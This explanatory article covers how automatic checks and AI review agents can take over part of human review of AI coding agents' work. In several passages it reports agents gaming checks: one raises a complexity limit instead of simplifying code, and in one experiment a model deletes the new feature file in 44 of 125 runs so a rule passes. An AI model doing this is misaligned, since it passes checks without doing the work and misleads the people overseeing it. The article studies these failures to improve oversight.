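# Computational and inferential sensors as a replacement for human review of AI agent output

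## Agents, sensors and human review

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Many agents write software, where a colleague has traditionally read each change before it became part of the product. Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them, and teams have begun to move part of the checking to sensors. A sensor is an automatic check that inspects the agent's output and reports errors the agent can act on. Some sensors are ordinary programs with fixed rules, and others are AI models that judge the work. Engineers and researchers disagree about how far sensors can replace human review, in which a person inspects the agent's output before anyone accepts it.

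The word "sensor" in this sense comes from *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) by Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. In an SE Radio podcast interview, *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), she said her terms were an attempt to name things developers were largely doing already. The terms have since spread, and Adobe's guide for engineers, *Five Control Layers*, uses them the same way.

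### One change, from request to merge

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants an online shop to refuse expired discount codes, so she types one sentence saying this into a coding agent. That sentence is her specification, a statement of what the work should do. The specification for a larger job might run to several files.

A coding agent's harness is everything that steers and checks the agent apart from the model itself. The maker of the coding tool supplies part of the harness, such as the standing instructions and the method of searching through code. The team that uses the tool can add an outer layer for its own codebase. Böckeler writes about this outer layer.

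Part of it consists of guides, the instructions or tools that steer the agent before it acts. The most familiar guide is a text file of a team's conventions. For the shop, the team might write that all dates are in Coordinated Universal Time and that only one folder may contain price calculations. A guide can also be a program, such as a "codemod", a script that rewrites code across many files according to fixed rules. In the SE Radio interview, Böckeler estimated that a codemod might do 80 or 90 percent of a large upgrade and leave the rest to the model.

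After the agent edits three files, the sensors run. A type checker, which verifies that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects, finds a function that compares a date with text. A linter, which searches code for patterns the team discourages, finds a function that is too long. A test, a small program that runs part of the product and compares the result with an expected one, fails because it relied on a discount code that expired two years ago. The agent reads the three reports, repairs the work and runs the sensors again. The developer doesn't need to watch this cycle, which is called the self-correction loop.

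How well the loop works depends partly on how people word the error messages. Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes an internal dashboard that she rebuilt with agents, giving them hardly any guides so that she could see how well they would do with sensor feedback alone. One of her rules barred the code that calls outside services from importing anything from the layer above it. She added a short summary of the layers and their functions to the tool's error message. The agent broke her layering rules a handful of times, then used the messages to correct itself.

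Her limit on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function, worked less well. The agent often raised the limit instead of simplifying the function, although it proposed good simplifications when she pressed it. She later found she had written no guidance for that message. This is one developer's experience with one application, with no controlled comparison. Still, the sensor detected the problem in both cases, but the repairs differed.

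Thoughtworks' *Feedback sensors for coding agents* (2026) recommends that sensors run during the coding session and report no problems before the agent commits the change (saves it to the project's history). In the shop's case, the agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that must be checked before it joins the main code. A shared server reruns the sensors on a clean machine and may add slower ones. Some of these checks are gates, which block the change until it passes, while others only advise. The shop's test suite is a gate. A review agent, an AI model instructed to look for problems in the change, only advises. It comments that the shop's telephone-order page still accepts expired codes, and the coding agent fixes that too.

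The change then goes to a human reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual procedure. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author responds and revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change. The shop's reviewer asks whether a code that expires on 5 December should still work on 5 December. The one-sentence specification didn't say, so the agent had guessed, both in the implementation and in its tests. The developer decides that the code should work until midnight, the agent revises, the reviewer approves, and the change merges.

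If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which means undoing the merge. Researchers often treat reverts as a sign of faulty changes, but teams also revert some changes as a precaution and fix some faults without reverting.

Many organisations sort changes into risk tiers, each with its own requirement for human approval. For example, a spelling correction in a help page might merge without a reviewer, while a change to the payment system might need two.

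Human review has purposes besides finding defects. Newman and colleagues list improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. Engineers at Meta add that authors follow coding standards more carefully when they know a peer will review their code.

### Before the act and after it

The distinction between guides and sensors comes from control engineering, the study of how to keep a machine or process in a desired state. Feedforward control acts on a prediction, as when a heating system starts up because the forecast is cold. Feedback control measures the result and corrects it, as a thermostat does. In Böckeler's scheme guides are feedforward and sensors are feedback, and she compares the whole harness to a "cybernetic governor", after the device that holds an engine at a steady speed. She expects an agent with only sensors to keep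 making and repairing the same mistakes, and an agent with only guides never to find out whether the rules worked. When a fault recurs, people are supposed to improve the guides and sensors as well as fix the code.

A thermostat needs a target temperature and a thermometer, and software does not always have an equivalent of either. Böckeler separates three things that a harness might regulate. Maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can change the code later, and tools developed over decades already measure parts of it. Architectural fitness covers qualities such as speed and security. Behaviour is whether the program does what its users need, and she considers it the hardest of the three to regulate. In the discount example, the developer could not have learned what should happen on 5 December by measuring the length of every function.

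### Computational and inferential sensors

Böckeler's other distinction concerns what carries out the check. A computational sensor is an ordinary program with fixed rules, such as a type checker, a linter or a test suite. An inferential sensor is one in which an AI model judges the work, such as the review agent that found the telephone-order page. (Guides divide in the same way: a codemod is computational, and a page of written conventions is inferential because a model has to interpret it.)

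The most obvious difference is speed. According to Böckeler, computational checks take milliseconds to seconds on an ordinary processor, so an agent can run them on every change. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to see whether the tests catch them, is a slower exception. In April she placed it among the resource-intensive checks that run only after a change is merged into the main code, but by May she was running an incremental version during the coding session.

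Inferential checks usually need graphics processors or similar chips, and they take longer and cost more than computational checks, since model providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text. Checking code can cost more than writing it. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, quotes the developer Cindy Sridharan, who uses 70 percent of her daily tokens to verify patches and only 20 to 30 percent to create them. That is one person's figure, but Fowler says people who run agents in large companies describe the same imbalance to him.

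A linter with the same rules also returns the same report on the same code every time, whereas a model may not. When Böckeler had a model review the structure of her dashboard a second time, with no memory of the first review, it raised an issue that the first review had missed. This was not an exact repetition, because she had given the second review an extra source of data, but she says the model mostly found confirmation in that data. She advises running such reviews several times when the result matters. Thoughtworks favours fixed tools where a team wants an objective and consistent answer, and model judgement where the rules are fuzzy.

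A computational sensor with a badly chosen rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Computational and inferential methods can also be mixed. Böckeler counts her test suite as a computational sensor, because a program runs it and the outcome follows fixed rules, but notes that an AI model wrote the tests. If the model misunderstood the task, the tests can repeat that misunderstanding every time they run. In one of her scheduled checks, a script collects the age and activity of every outside library, and a model then writes recommendations from the list.

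### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Any check, human or automatic, can let faulty work through or flag sound work. The miss rate is the share of faulty work that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that it flags.

An example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives a sense of the arithmetic. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a statistical model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, a failure in the running service. It does not name errors that an agent could repair, so it is not a sensor in the full sense, but the counting is the same. As an illustration of its performance they give a setting that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose, purely for the sake of round numbers, that 10 changes in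 1,000 would cause an incident:

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, and the false alarm rate is 94 out of 990, or about 9.5 percent. Only 6 of the 100 flagged changes are faulty, because faulty changes are rare to begin with, so neither rate alone gives the chance that a flagged change is faulty. Of the changes the check passes, less than half a percent are faulty, compared with 1 percent before checking. An accurate description of the check could therefore make it look good or bad, depending on which of these figures it includes.

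Lowering either the miss rate or the false alarm rate usually raises the other. A team that flags every change misses nothing but has a false alarm rate of 100 percent. People ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, as Böckeler says she has often seen with linters. An agent is more likely to act on them, and she worries that too many reports could lead it to rewrite sound code needlessly.

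Estimating a miss rate also requires an independent way to find out which changes were faulty. Meta's example counts incidents, so a fault that slowed the service slightly, or that someone quietly fixed the next day, might not appear in the table.

### Why the question arises now

Code review used to keep pace with code writing, almost by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it (Osmani, 2026, *Agentic Code Review*). Now that agents write code, reviewers no longer have that advantage.

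Some of the clearest figures come from Meta, where engineers call a proposed code change a "diff" and merging it "landing". Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9 percent and diffs per developer per month rose by 51 percent. They attribute more than 80 percent of that increase to agentic AI. If both figures describe roughly the same population of diffs, each developer was sending about three times as many lines to review as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell (the paper does not give the size of the drop), and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

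Reviewers are also under pressure outside Meta, which is unusual in having one enormous shared codebase and its own tools. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from hundreds of firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. The August version found that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23 percent, that review took longer, and that a larger share of changes needed revision. The November version uses newer data and finds larger effects. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the November estimates as a 35.7 percent rise in pull requests and a 56.1 percent rise in the time from submission to approval.

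The same version estimates that firms put 43.4 percent more labour into review and 22.7 percent less into writing code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. So the extra code at these firms has so far had a clearer effect on reviewers' workload than on quality, though Woodruff points out that the study has no data on production incidents.

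## How computational sensors find errors and what they cannot see

Computational sensors are usually the cheapest way to reduce the checking that human reviewers do. Böckeler ran seven of them while agents rebuilt her dashboard, a TypeScript application that charts activity in chat spaces. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* lists a type checker, the linter ESLint, the security scanner Semgrep, a dependency checker, a test suite with coverage measurement, mutation testing, and GitLeaks, which looks for passwords and keys before each commit. Some of these tools only read the code, and others run it.

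Suppose that the agent working on the online shop wrote this function, with one mistake in the last line:

```python
def final_price(price: int, code: Code, today: date) -> int:
    discount = 0
    if code.expires >= today:
        discount = code.amount
    if discount > price:
        discount = price
    return price + discount    # should be price - discount
```

A customer with a $5 code and a $30 order would pay $35. Several kinds of sensor would pass this function anyway, for different reasons.

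### Type checkers and compilers

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds without running the program. If another part of the shop passed today's date to `final_price` as text, the checker would report the line, the type it expected and the type it found. In typed languages, the compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, includes the same check. Its message may also propose a repair, such as converting one type to another. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes this process. The faulty last line passes the type check because adding two whole numbers gives a whole number, as subtracting them would.

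Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured how compiler feedback affects generated code. They gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C, once with a single attempt and once with up to five attempts, showing the models the compiler's error messages between attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed, and the study did not test their behaviour. In *PROBE* (2026), which did, compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed functional tests by only about five points on average.

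The gain can be much larger in an unusual language. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) tested models on ABAP, the business programming language of the software company SAP. GPT-5's success rate rose from 19 percent to 53 percent after two rounds of compiler feedback and to 77 percent after five. GPT-5 was probably less proficient in ABAP and so made more of the mistakes that a compiler can detect. These experiments used older or smaller models than teams now use for serious work, so I don't expect the same gains today.

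### Linters and the wording of their messages

A linter reports which rule the code broke and on which line. According to *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, the typical AI faults that a linter finds most easily are functions with too many arguments, long files, long functions and high complexity. ESLint's default settings did not check for any of these, so Böckeler had to set the limits herself.

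She also replaced some of the standard messages with repair instructions. ESLint can warn about each use of TypeScript's `any` type, which switches off type checking for a value. In her version of the warning, she explained that types help to avoid errors but that needless ones clutter the code. She told the agent to use its judgment and, if it kept the `any`, to suppress the warning with a written reason. She also let the agent raise size limits slightly when restructuring seemed unnecessary or impossible. The rule would then fire again if the code grew further. She found the resulting list of exceptions a good place to start her own review.

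The agent kept raising the complexity limit, which had no such instruction. She takes this as a sign that the wording matters, but the reason may be that complexity is harder to reduce than length.

*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment with a similar result. A model wrote optimisation problems in a specialised language, and the compiler reported errors in varying detail. Adding the location of a syntax error to a bare "Syntax error" message had a negligible effect, but full diagnostics that the model could act on produced a marked improvement.

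A fall in warnings from a linter or similar analyser is weak evidence that code is becoming easier to maintain. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reran ten techniques for improving AI-written code on four models, with the same number of model calls for each. One technique returned an analyser's findings to the model for repair. Another generated several versions of the program and kept the best, ranked partly by the analyser's findings. The repair technique beat the second only on the number of issues the analyser counted, and an AI judge rated the repaired code lower on every model.

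The shop's function would pass all of Böckeler's limits. It is short, it takes three arguments, and it has only three paths.

### Security scanners

A security scanner looks for code that resembles a known weakness. Simple rules match a pattern, such as a password written into a file. More elaborate rules trace data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous operation, such as a database command. The scanner reports the weakness and the line, which shows the agent where to add a check or use a safer function.

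It is much harder to write a pattern for something that is missing. If the shop let any logged-in customer create discount codes, every line of the code could look normal, and a scanner would need information about who is allowed to create them. Faults that cross several functions are also hard to detect. *ProdPilot* (2026) summarises a method that reduced detected vulnerabilities by up to 33 percent but left flaws that involved several functions or external systems.

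A clean scan means only that none of the scanner's rules matched. Kadam found that security techniques reduced scanner hits far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure. In the same evaluation, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark drawn from real repositories.

### Dependency rules

Linters mostly examine one file or function at a time. A dependency checker reads the import statements, which let one file use code from another, and compares them with a plan of which code may use which. Böckeler's plan had web routes at the top, services below them, and the code that calls outside systems and the code that does calculations at the bottom.

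She introduced the rules about halfway through, when the folders were already somewhat haphazard, and an agent wrote most of the awkward configuration. The agent repaired the few violations itself, but she had to require every new file to sit somewhere in the planned structure to stop it from creating folders that no rule covered.

Such rules can cover only what is visible in imports, file names and folders. Her three web routes were almost identical, which broke no rule, and only an AI review of the structure caught the duplication. Raw import counts did not help much either. A model given only those counts flagged a component as a problem when she had made it a hub on purpose.

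*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) reports the best experiment on rules of this kind. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Typical defects were a data module that imported a web route and a new command without the test the project requires. Three Anthropic models worked on each pull request five times with only an instruction to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. They worked on it another five times with a list of findings from a commercial checker, each with a location and a repair goal, and had a second attempt if findings remained. A run counted as a repair only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

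| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Repaired with findings, deletion check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | 85% |

The last column concerns a shortcut: an agent can satisfy a rule by deleting the new file that breaks it, along with the feature the developer wanted. When working alone, Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs. It would have scored 80 percent instead of 45 if the score had measured only whether the defect was gone. The commercial checker also reports deleted files, and with that report switched on, Fable deleted no files. In some Python runs, however, agents kept the file but removed the offending code from it, which the deletion check did not cover.

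Findings helped mostly with rules that the code does not reveal. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, models without findings repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. On architecture rules, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and 35 to 45 with them. On five correct pull requests, agents working alone changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, while agents given an empty list of findings never changed it. The two groups also had different instructions, so the empty list may not fully explain the difference.

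Wynter works for the company that makes the checker and does not describe its internals, so it may not be purely computational. More importantly, she had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that her planted defects broke, while the agents working alone mostly had to infer them. The experiment therefore shows the value of telling an agent which rule it broke and where, but not that a sensor is better than a written guide with the same rules. Together, nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects, because most of the rules existed only in the projects' own conventions. Some of these tools accept custom rules, but someone has to write them.

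In one case, the checker's report made Haiku's repairs worse. A change had broken four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. Without the report, Haiku repaired all four calls in each of five runs. With the report, it repaired only the reported call in four runs out of five. An incomplete list of errors can be worse than no list if the agent treats it as complete.

### Tests and coverage

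Tests are the first kind of sensor that could catch the plus sign. A test compares the actual result with the expected one. This comparison is called an assertion, and when it fails, the agent gets the input and both results. When an old test fails, the agent must decide whether it has broken something or the test is out of date because the intended behaviour has changed. Böckeler warns that the agent does not always decide correctly.

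A test cannot detect faults on inputs that nobody chose or in results that nobody checked. Coverage tools address part of this problem by recording which code the tests ran. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executed. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reached, so an `if` contributes two branches, one for true and one for false. The coverage report shows the agent which lines and branches no test has reached.

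Here is a test for the shop's function, in which `code_worth` makes a discount code that expires next year:

```python
def test_final_price():
    assert final_price(30, code_worth(50), TODAY) is not None
    assert final_price(30, code_worth(5), TODAY) is not None
```

The first call makes both `if` conditions true, so every statement runs and statement coverage is 100 percent. The second call makes the second condition false. Neither call makes the first condition false, so the tests reach only three of the four branches, or 75 percent. The untested branch is for an expired code, the case the change was meant to handle. The test also misses the plus sign, even though that line ran twice, because it checks only whether the function returned something.

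In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler found the same two percentages in a real file. The file, `mappers.ts`, had 100 percent statement coverage and 75 percent branch coverage, but no unit tests of its own functions. The coverage came from a large acceptance test that called those functions while exercising the application from end to end. When a tool planted small faults in the file, the test suite failed to detect 13 of them. A later change to one of those functions could have broken the display of a graph without failing a test.

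*SWE Atlas* (2026) describes an agent that wrote such a test. GPT-5.4 was testing an email-handling function and chose the case in which the program has already seen all the messages, so it asserted that the result was zero. The researchers then replaced the whole body of the function with a line that returned zero. The test's other assertions also held for a function that does nothing, so the test still passed.

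On the usual measures, agents write stronger test suites than people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three coding agents write new ones. The agents' tests covered between 87 and 93 percent of lines on average, compared with 76 percent for the human tests. When the researchers replaced function bodies with stubs that do nothing, to find empty tests, between 8 and 14 percent of the agents' tests still passed, compared with 11 percent of the human tests. Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests, and it shrank on larger projects.

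A second part of that study examined 675 records of one agent at work. In 56 percent of them, the agent never measured coverage. It ran the tests, fixed the ones that failed and stopped when they passed. A team that wants to use coverage as a sensor may have to give the agent the coverage report.

### Property-based tests

A programmer can state a property that should hold for all inputs and let a tool generate hundreds of them, instead of choosing each one by hand. For the shop, a sensible property is that the final price is never below zero or above the original price. The plus sign violates this property as soon as the tool generates a valid code, and the agent receives the input that failed, such as a $1 order with a $1 code.

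In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) say that a property-based test needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and a way to judge the result. They applied two AI test writers to ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 of the 136 reports that did not duplicate existing ones.

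A failure can also mean that the property was wrong. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer properties for 100 popular Python packages. They reviewed the resulting bug reports by hand and judged 56 percent valid. That was an older agent, but an agent may still change correct code to satisfy a mistaken property.

The tool may also fail to generate an input that exposes the fault. *PBT-Bench* (2026) planted faults that the libraries' own tests did not catch, and the best agent's tests found 83 percent of them. Faulty code can also satisfy the property. For example, a version of `final_price` that accepted expired codes would still return a price between zero and the original.

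### Mutation testing

Coverage measures which code the tests ran, but not whether they would detect a fault in it. Mutation testing measures this by running the tests on versions of the program that each contain a planted fault, called mutants. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose the developer corrects the plus sign and replaces the two weak assertions with `== 0` and `== 25`. The tests now catch a mutant that turns the minus back into a plus. They miss one that removes the expiry check, because no test uses an expired code. Catching a mutant that turns `>=` into `>` in the expiry check would require a test with a code that expires today, the case the shop's reviewer asked about. No test can catch a mutant that turns `discount > price` into `discount >= price`, because both versions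 give the same price when the two numbers are equal. Such equivalent mutants are false alarms, and an agent could waste effort on them.

An agent can use the mutation report to work out what kind of test is missing. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) labels each mutant in the code as killed, survived or not covered. An uncovered mutant requires a new input, and a survivor on a covered line usually requires a stronger assertion. In *LoLBench* (2026), the original tests killed 61 percent of 1,688 mutants. After agents saw the survivors and added tests, the combined suite killed 96 percent.

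Böckeler calls mutation testing crucial when agents write most of the tests, although she started her incremental runs by hand instead of running it continuously. The tool's results file was so large that she had to write a small script to let her agent query it without filling its context window.

A high mutation score still has a large gap behind it, because the tool takes the existing program as its standard. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, separated two steps in finding a fault. A test triggers the fault if the faulty program gives a different result from a correct one. It detects the fault if its assertion then fails. They collected faulty programs from five models and selected AI-written tests until these reached the highest available score on one of three measures:

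| Tests selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

The very low detection rates come from a sample of hard cases. The researchers discarded about 59 percent of the faulty programs because the faults were too easy to find, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and model. The gap between triggering a fault and detecting it is more informative. The tests often triggered the faulty behaviour and then asserted that it was correct, because the models had based the expected results on the faulty code (a later section discusses such tests further). Selecting for a high mutation score did not help much, since a test that asserts the wrong answer kills mutants just as well as one that asserts the right answer.

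### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas a property-based test only tries many of them. Someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement and constructs a proof that the program satisfies it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a compression program written in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. The proof shows that compressing and then decompressing any data returns exactly the original. If a proof fails, the checker reports the failed step or the unproved goal. The agent then has to work out whether the program is wrong or the agent just hasn't found the proof.

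Until recently this took experts years, so few projects attempted it. AI agents have changed that within months:

- In April 2026, Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reported that agents had produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases, with almost no human work, and had found bugs in a drone autopilot.
- In October, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports.
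- In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

The effort of writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle, but someone still has to choose what to prove. An agent could prove that the shop's final price never exceeds the original price, but a function that ignores every discount code would satisfy that theorem.

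Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *VeriEquivBench*. A function should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but its specification requires only that the result is at least *a*, so a function that always returns *a* would pass. They therefore also prove that the specification permits only the result the code produces. This exposes a specification that is too weak, but not one that precisely describes the wrong behaviour, so they also translate the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. Expert-written specifications contain errors too. An earlier analysis had found them in 10 percent of the specifications in one collection, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18 percent.

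A proof also rests on software that it does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program with 105 million runs on generated inputs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the application code, but they did expose two bugs outside the proofs. One could make the program fail in a way that no specification had ruled out, and the other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. The proof checker can also have faults, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that Lean's developers had to repair.

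Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the examples above support their conclusion. A proof can save a reviewer from checking whether the code does what the specification requires, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the specification is right.

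### Why some code is easier to check

How much these sensors can do depends on a property of the code that *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls "harnessability". A typed language comes with a type checker, and clear boundaries between modules can be enforced with dependency rules. If the code lacks this structure, a team has to add it before building the sensors that rely on it.

The shop's function is easy to test because it receives today's date as an argument, so a test can supply any date. In an old codebase, the same calculation might sit inside a 2,000-line function that reads the clock, queries the database and sends an email. A test would then need a fake clock, a prepared database and some way to stop the email. A type checker would also be less useful if the code passed dates and prices as text.

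In Wynter's comparison of free tools, the ordinary Rust build detected 6 of the 10 defects in Rust projects, partly because the projects divide their code into packages, and a forbidden dependency between packages created a cycle that stopped the build. Two standard C++ analysers detected none of the 12 defects in C++ projects, although one ran without the projects' build settings, which limited what it could analyse.

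*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) also offers some evidence from daily work, measuring the share of commits in one company's codebase that were fixes. With Anthropic's Opus model, the share was 42 percent for TypeScript, which has a type checker, and 48 percent for Python, which the team did not type-check. When the company switched to a weaker model on its own machines, the share rose to 63 percent for TypeScript and 87 percent for Python. The type checker seems to have caught more of the weaker model's errors before they reached a commit. However, the company used the two languages for different jobs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of types.

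Code can also become harder to check as agents add to it. In Böckeler's dashboard, changing how users specify a date range meant editing more than 40 files, because the agents had passed the same values separately through every layer. Her sensors had not prevented this. She expects harnesses to be hardest to build for old applications with many accumulated shortcuts, which are also the applications that need them most.

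## How inferential sensors judge work

No fixed rule in the online shop covered the telephone-order page that still accepted expired codes. The agent had not touched that page, and its tests still passed. The review agent could find the fault because it could read the developer's request, look for other places that accept discount codes and notice that one of them lacked the new check. An inferential sensor consists of a model, material to read, instructions and a way to filter the answers.

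### From a change to a comment

Code Review, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, reads pull requests on GitHub. According to Anthropic's documentation, a review can start when someone opens a pull request, after each later push, or only when someone requests it.

The reviewing agents receive the lines that the change adds and removes. They can also read the rest of the codebase, which they need because a changed function doesn't show what its callers expect from it. They also read two files that the team writes. CLAUDE.md contains the project's general conventions, which the coding agent follows too. REVIEW.md contains instructions for reviews only, and the product copies its full text into the instructions of every reviewing agent. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break the running software, not for poor formatting or missing tests.

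A reviewer also needs to know what was requested, for example from the pull request's description. The shop's telephone-order page had always accepted expired codes, so a model that saw only the source code would have had no reason to call this a fault.

Several agents then search at the same time, each for a different class of fault. Anthropic also offers a separate plugin with five reviewers, described on its *Code Review* plugin page. One checks the change against CLAUDE.md, and another looks for bugs. The other three use the code's history, the comments on earlier pull requests, and the explanatory comments in the code.

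Other agents check the search's candidate findings before anyone sees them. Suppose one agent reports that the shop's `final_price` could return a negative price. A verifier reads the function, sees that the discount can never exceed the price, and drops the finding. *Claude Code Review*, by Redwerk, a development firm that sells Claude Code automation, describes this step as an attempt to disprove each finding. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that several verifiers vote on each finding on Anthropic's own Claude Code team. The plugin instead scores each finding from 0 to 100 for confidence and, by default, posts only those that score 80 or more.

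This division of labour is older than these products. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) describes a 2023 system in which "auditor" agents proposed possible vulnerabilities and "critic" agents scored them. Dividing the work this way lets the searching agents report doubtful candidates without flooding the developer. However, the verifiers can't catch a fault that every searcher missed, and they may discard a real one.

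Finally, Code Review merges duplicates, ranks the findings and posts each one on the line concerned, with an explanation of how it verified the problem. It uses three labels:

- "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging.
- "Nit" means a minor issue.
- "Pre-existing" means a bug that was in the codebase before the change.

A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The findings do not block a merge by themselves, but a team can write a gate that reads the number of Important findings.

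Anthropic made Code Review part of a larger suite, Claude Ship, on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that teams can now choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository. Another agent in the suite fixes problems found in reviews and tests, completing the self-correction loop. A third agent can approve changes that a team's policy allows.

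### What Anthropic's figures measure

After Anthropic began using Code Review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The starting share was low because output per engineer had tripled in a year and many changes got only a skim. The increase is good evidence that changes received more scrutiny, but it doesn't show how many faults the comments prevented, since a comment can be mistaken or concern a fault that was already there. It also doesn't show how many faults remained in the 46 percent of pull requests without a substantive comment.

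Larger changes had more findings. Among pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84 percent had findings, and the average was 7.5. Among those with fewer than 50 lines, 31 percent had findings, and the average was 0.5. But the large changes had fewer findings per line, at most 7.5 per 1,000 lines compared with at least 10 for the small ones. Small changes may contain more faults per line, or the agents may search large ones less thoroughly.

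Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. The false alarm rate is a different measure, the share of sound changes that were flagged. The reported figure also leaves out any incorrect findings that engineers ignored instead of marking.

Individual cases show more clearly what such a reviewer can add. In one, a single-line change to a running service looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. In the open-source storage software TrueNAS, the agents found that code next to a change was silently erasing a store of encryption keys whenever the system synchronised. A later section covers tests of how many faults such reviewers miss.

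### Design choices and the errors they address

**A fresh context.** A model's context is the text available to it while it works. After an agent writes a change, its context still contains its reasoning, including any mistaken assumptions. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, that an agent grading its own work will report success whenever it believes it has succeeded, and will not reopen a source it has already cited. Their grader therefore starts with only the finished work and the criteria. It doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, but it may still make the same mistakes because of tendencies that come from training, which a later section discusses.

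**Specific criteria.** Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documentation contrasts a useful criterion (a data file has a price column with numeric values) with a useless one (the data looks good). Nowicki and Bhat say that a grader approves everything by default, because it can treat a vague criterion as met once it finds a paragraph on the right subject. For code review, Anthropic suggests a rule in REVIEW.md that any claim about behaviour must cite a file and line instead of guessing from a function's name. It also suggests limiting minor comments and listing files to skip, but warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes its most important rules.

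**Tools for running the code.** A model that only reads code has to predict what the code will do. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends giving agents the means to start the application, operate it as a user would and inspect the result. In the shop, an agent could place a telephone order with an expired code and see whether the price changed. Code Review may not run the code. Anthropic says its verification step checks findings against "actual code behavior", but Redwerk says the product does not execute the code. If Redwerk is right, a team has to get evidence of how the code behaves when run from its tests or from another agent.

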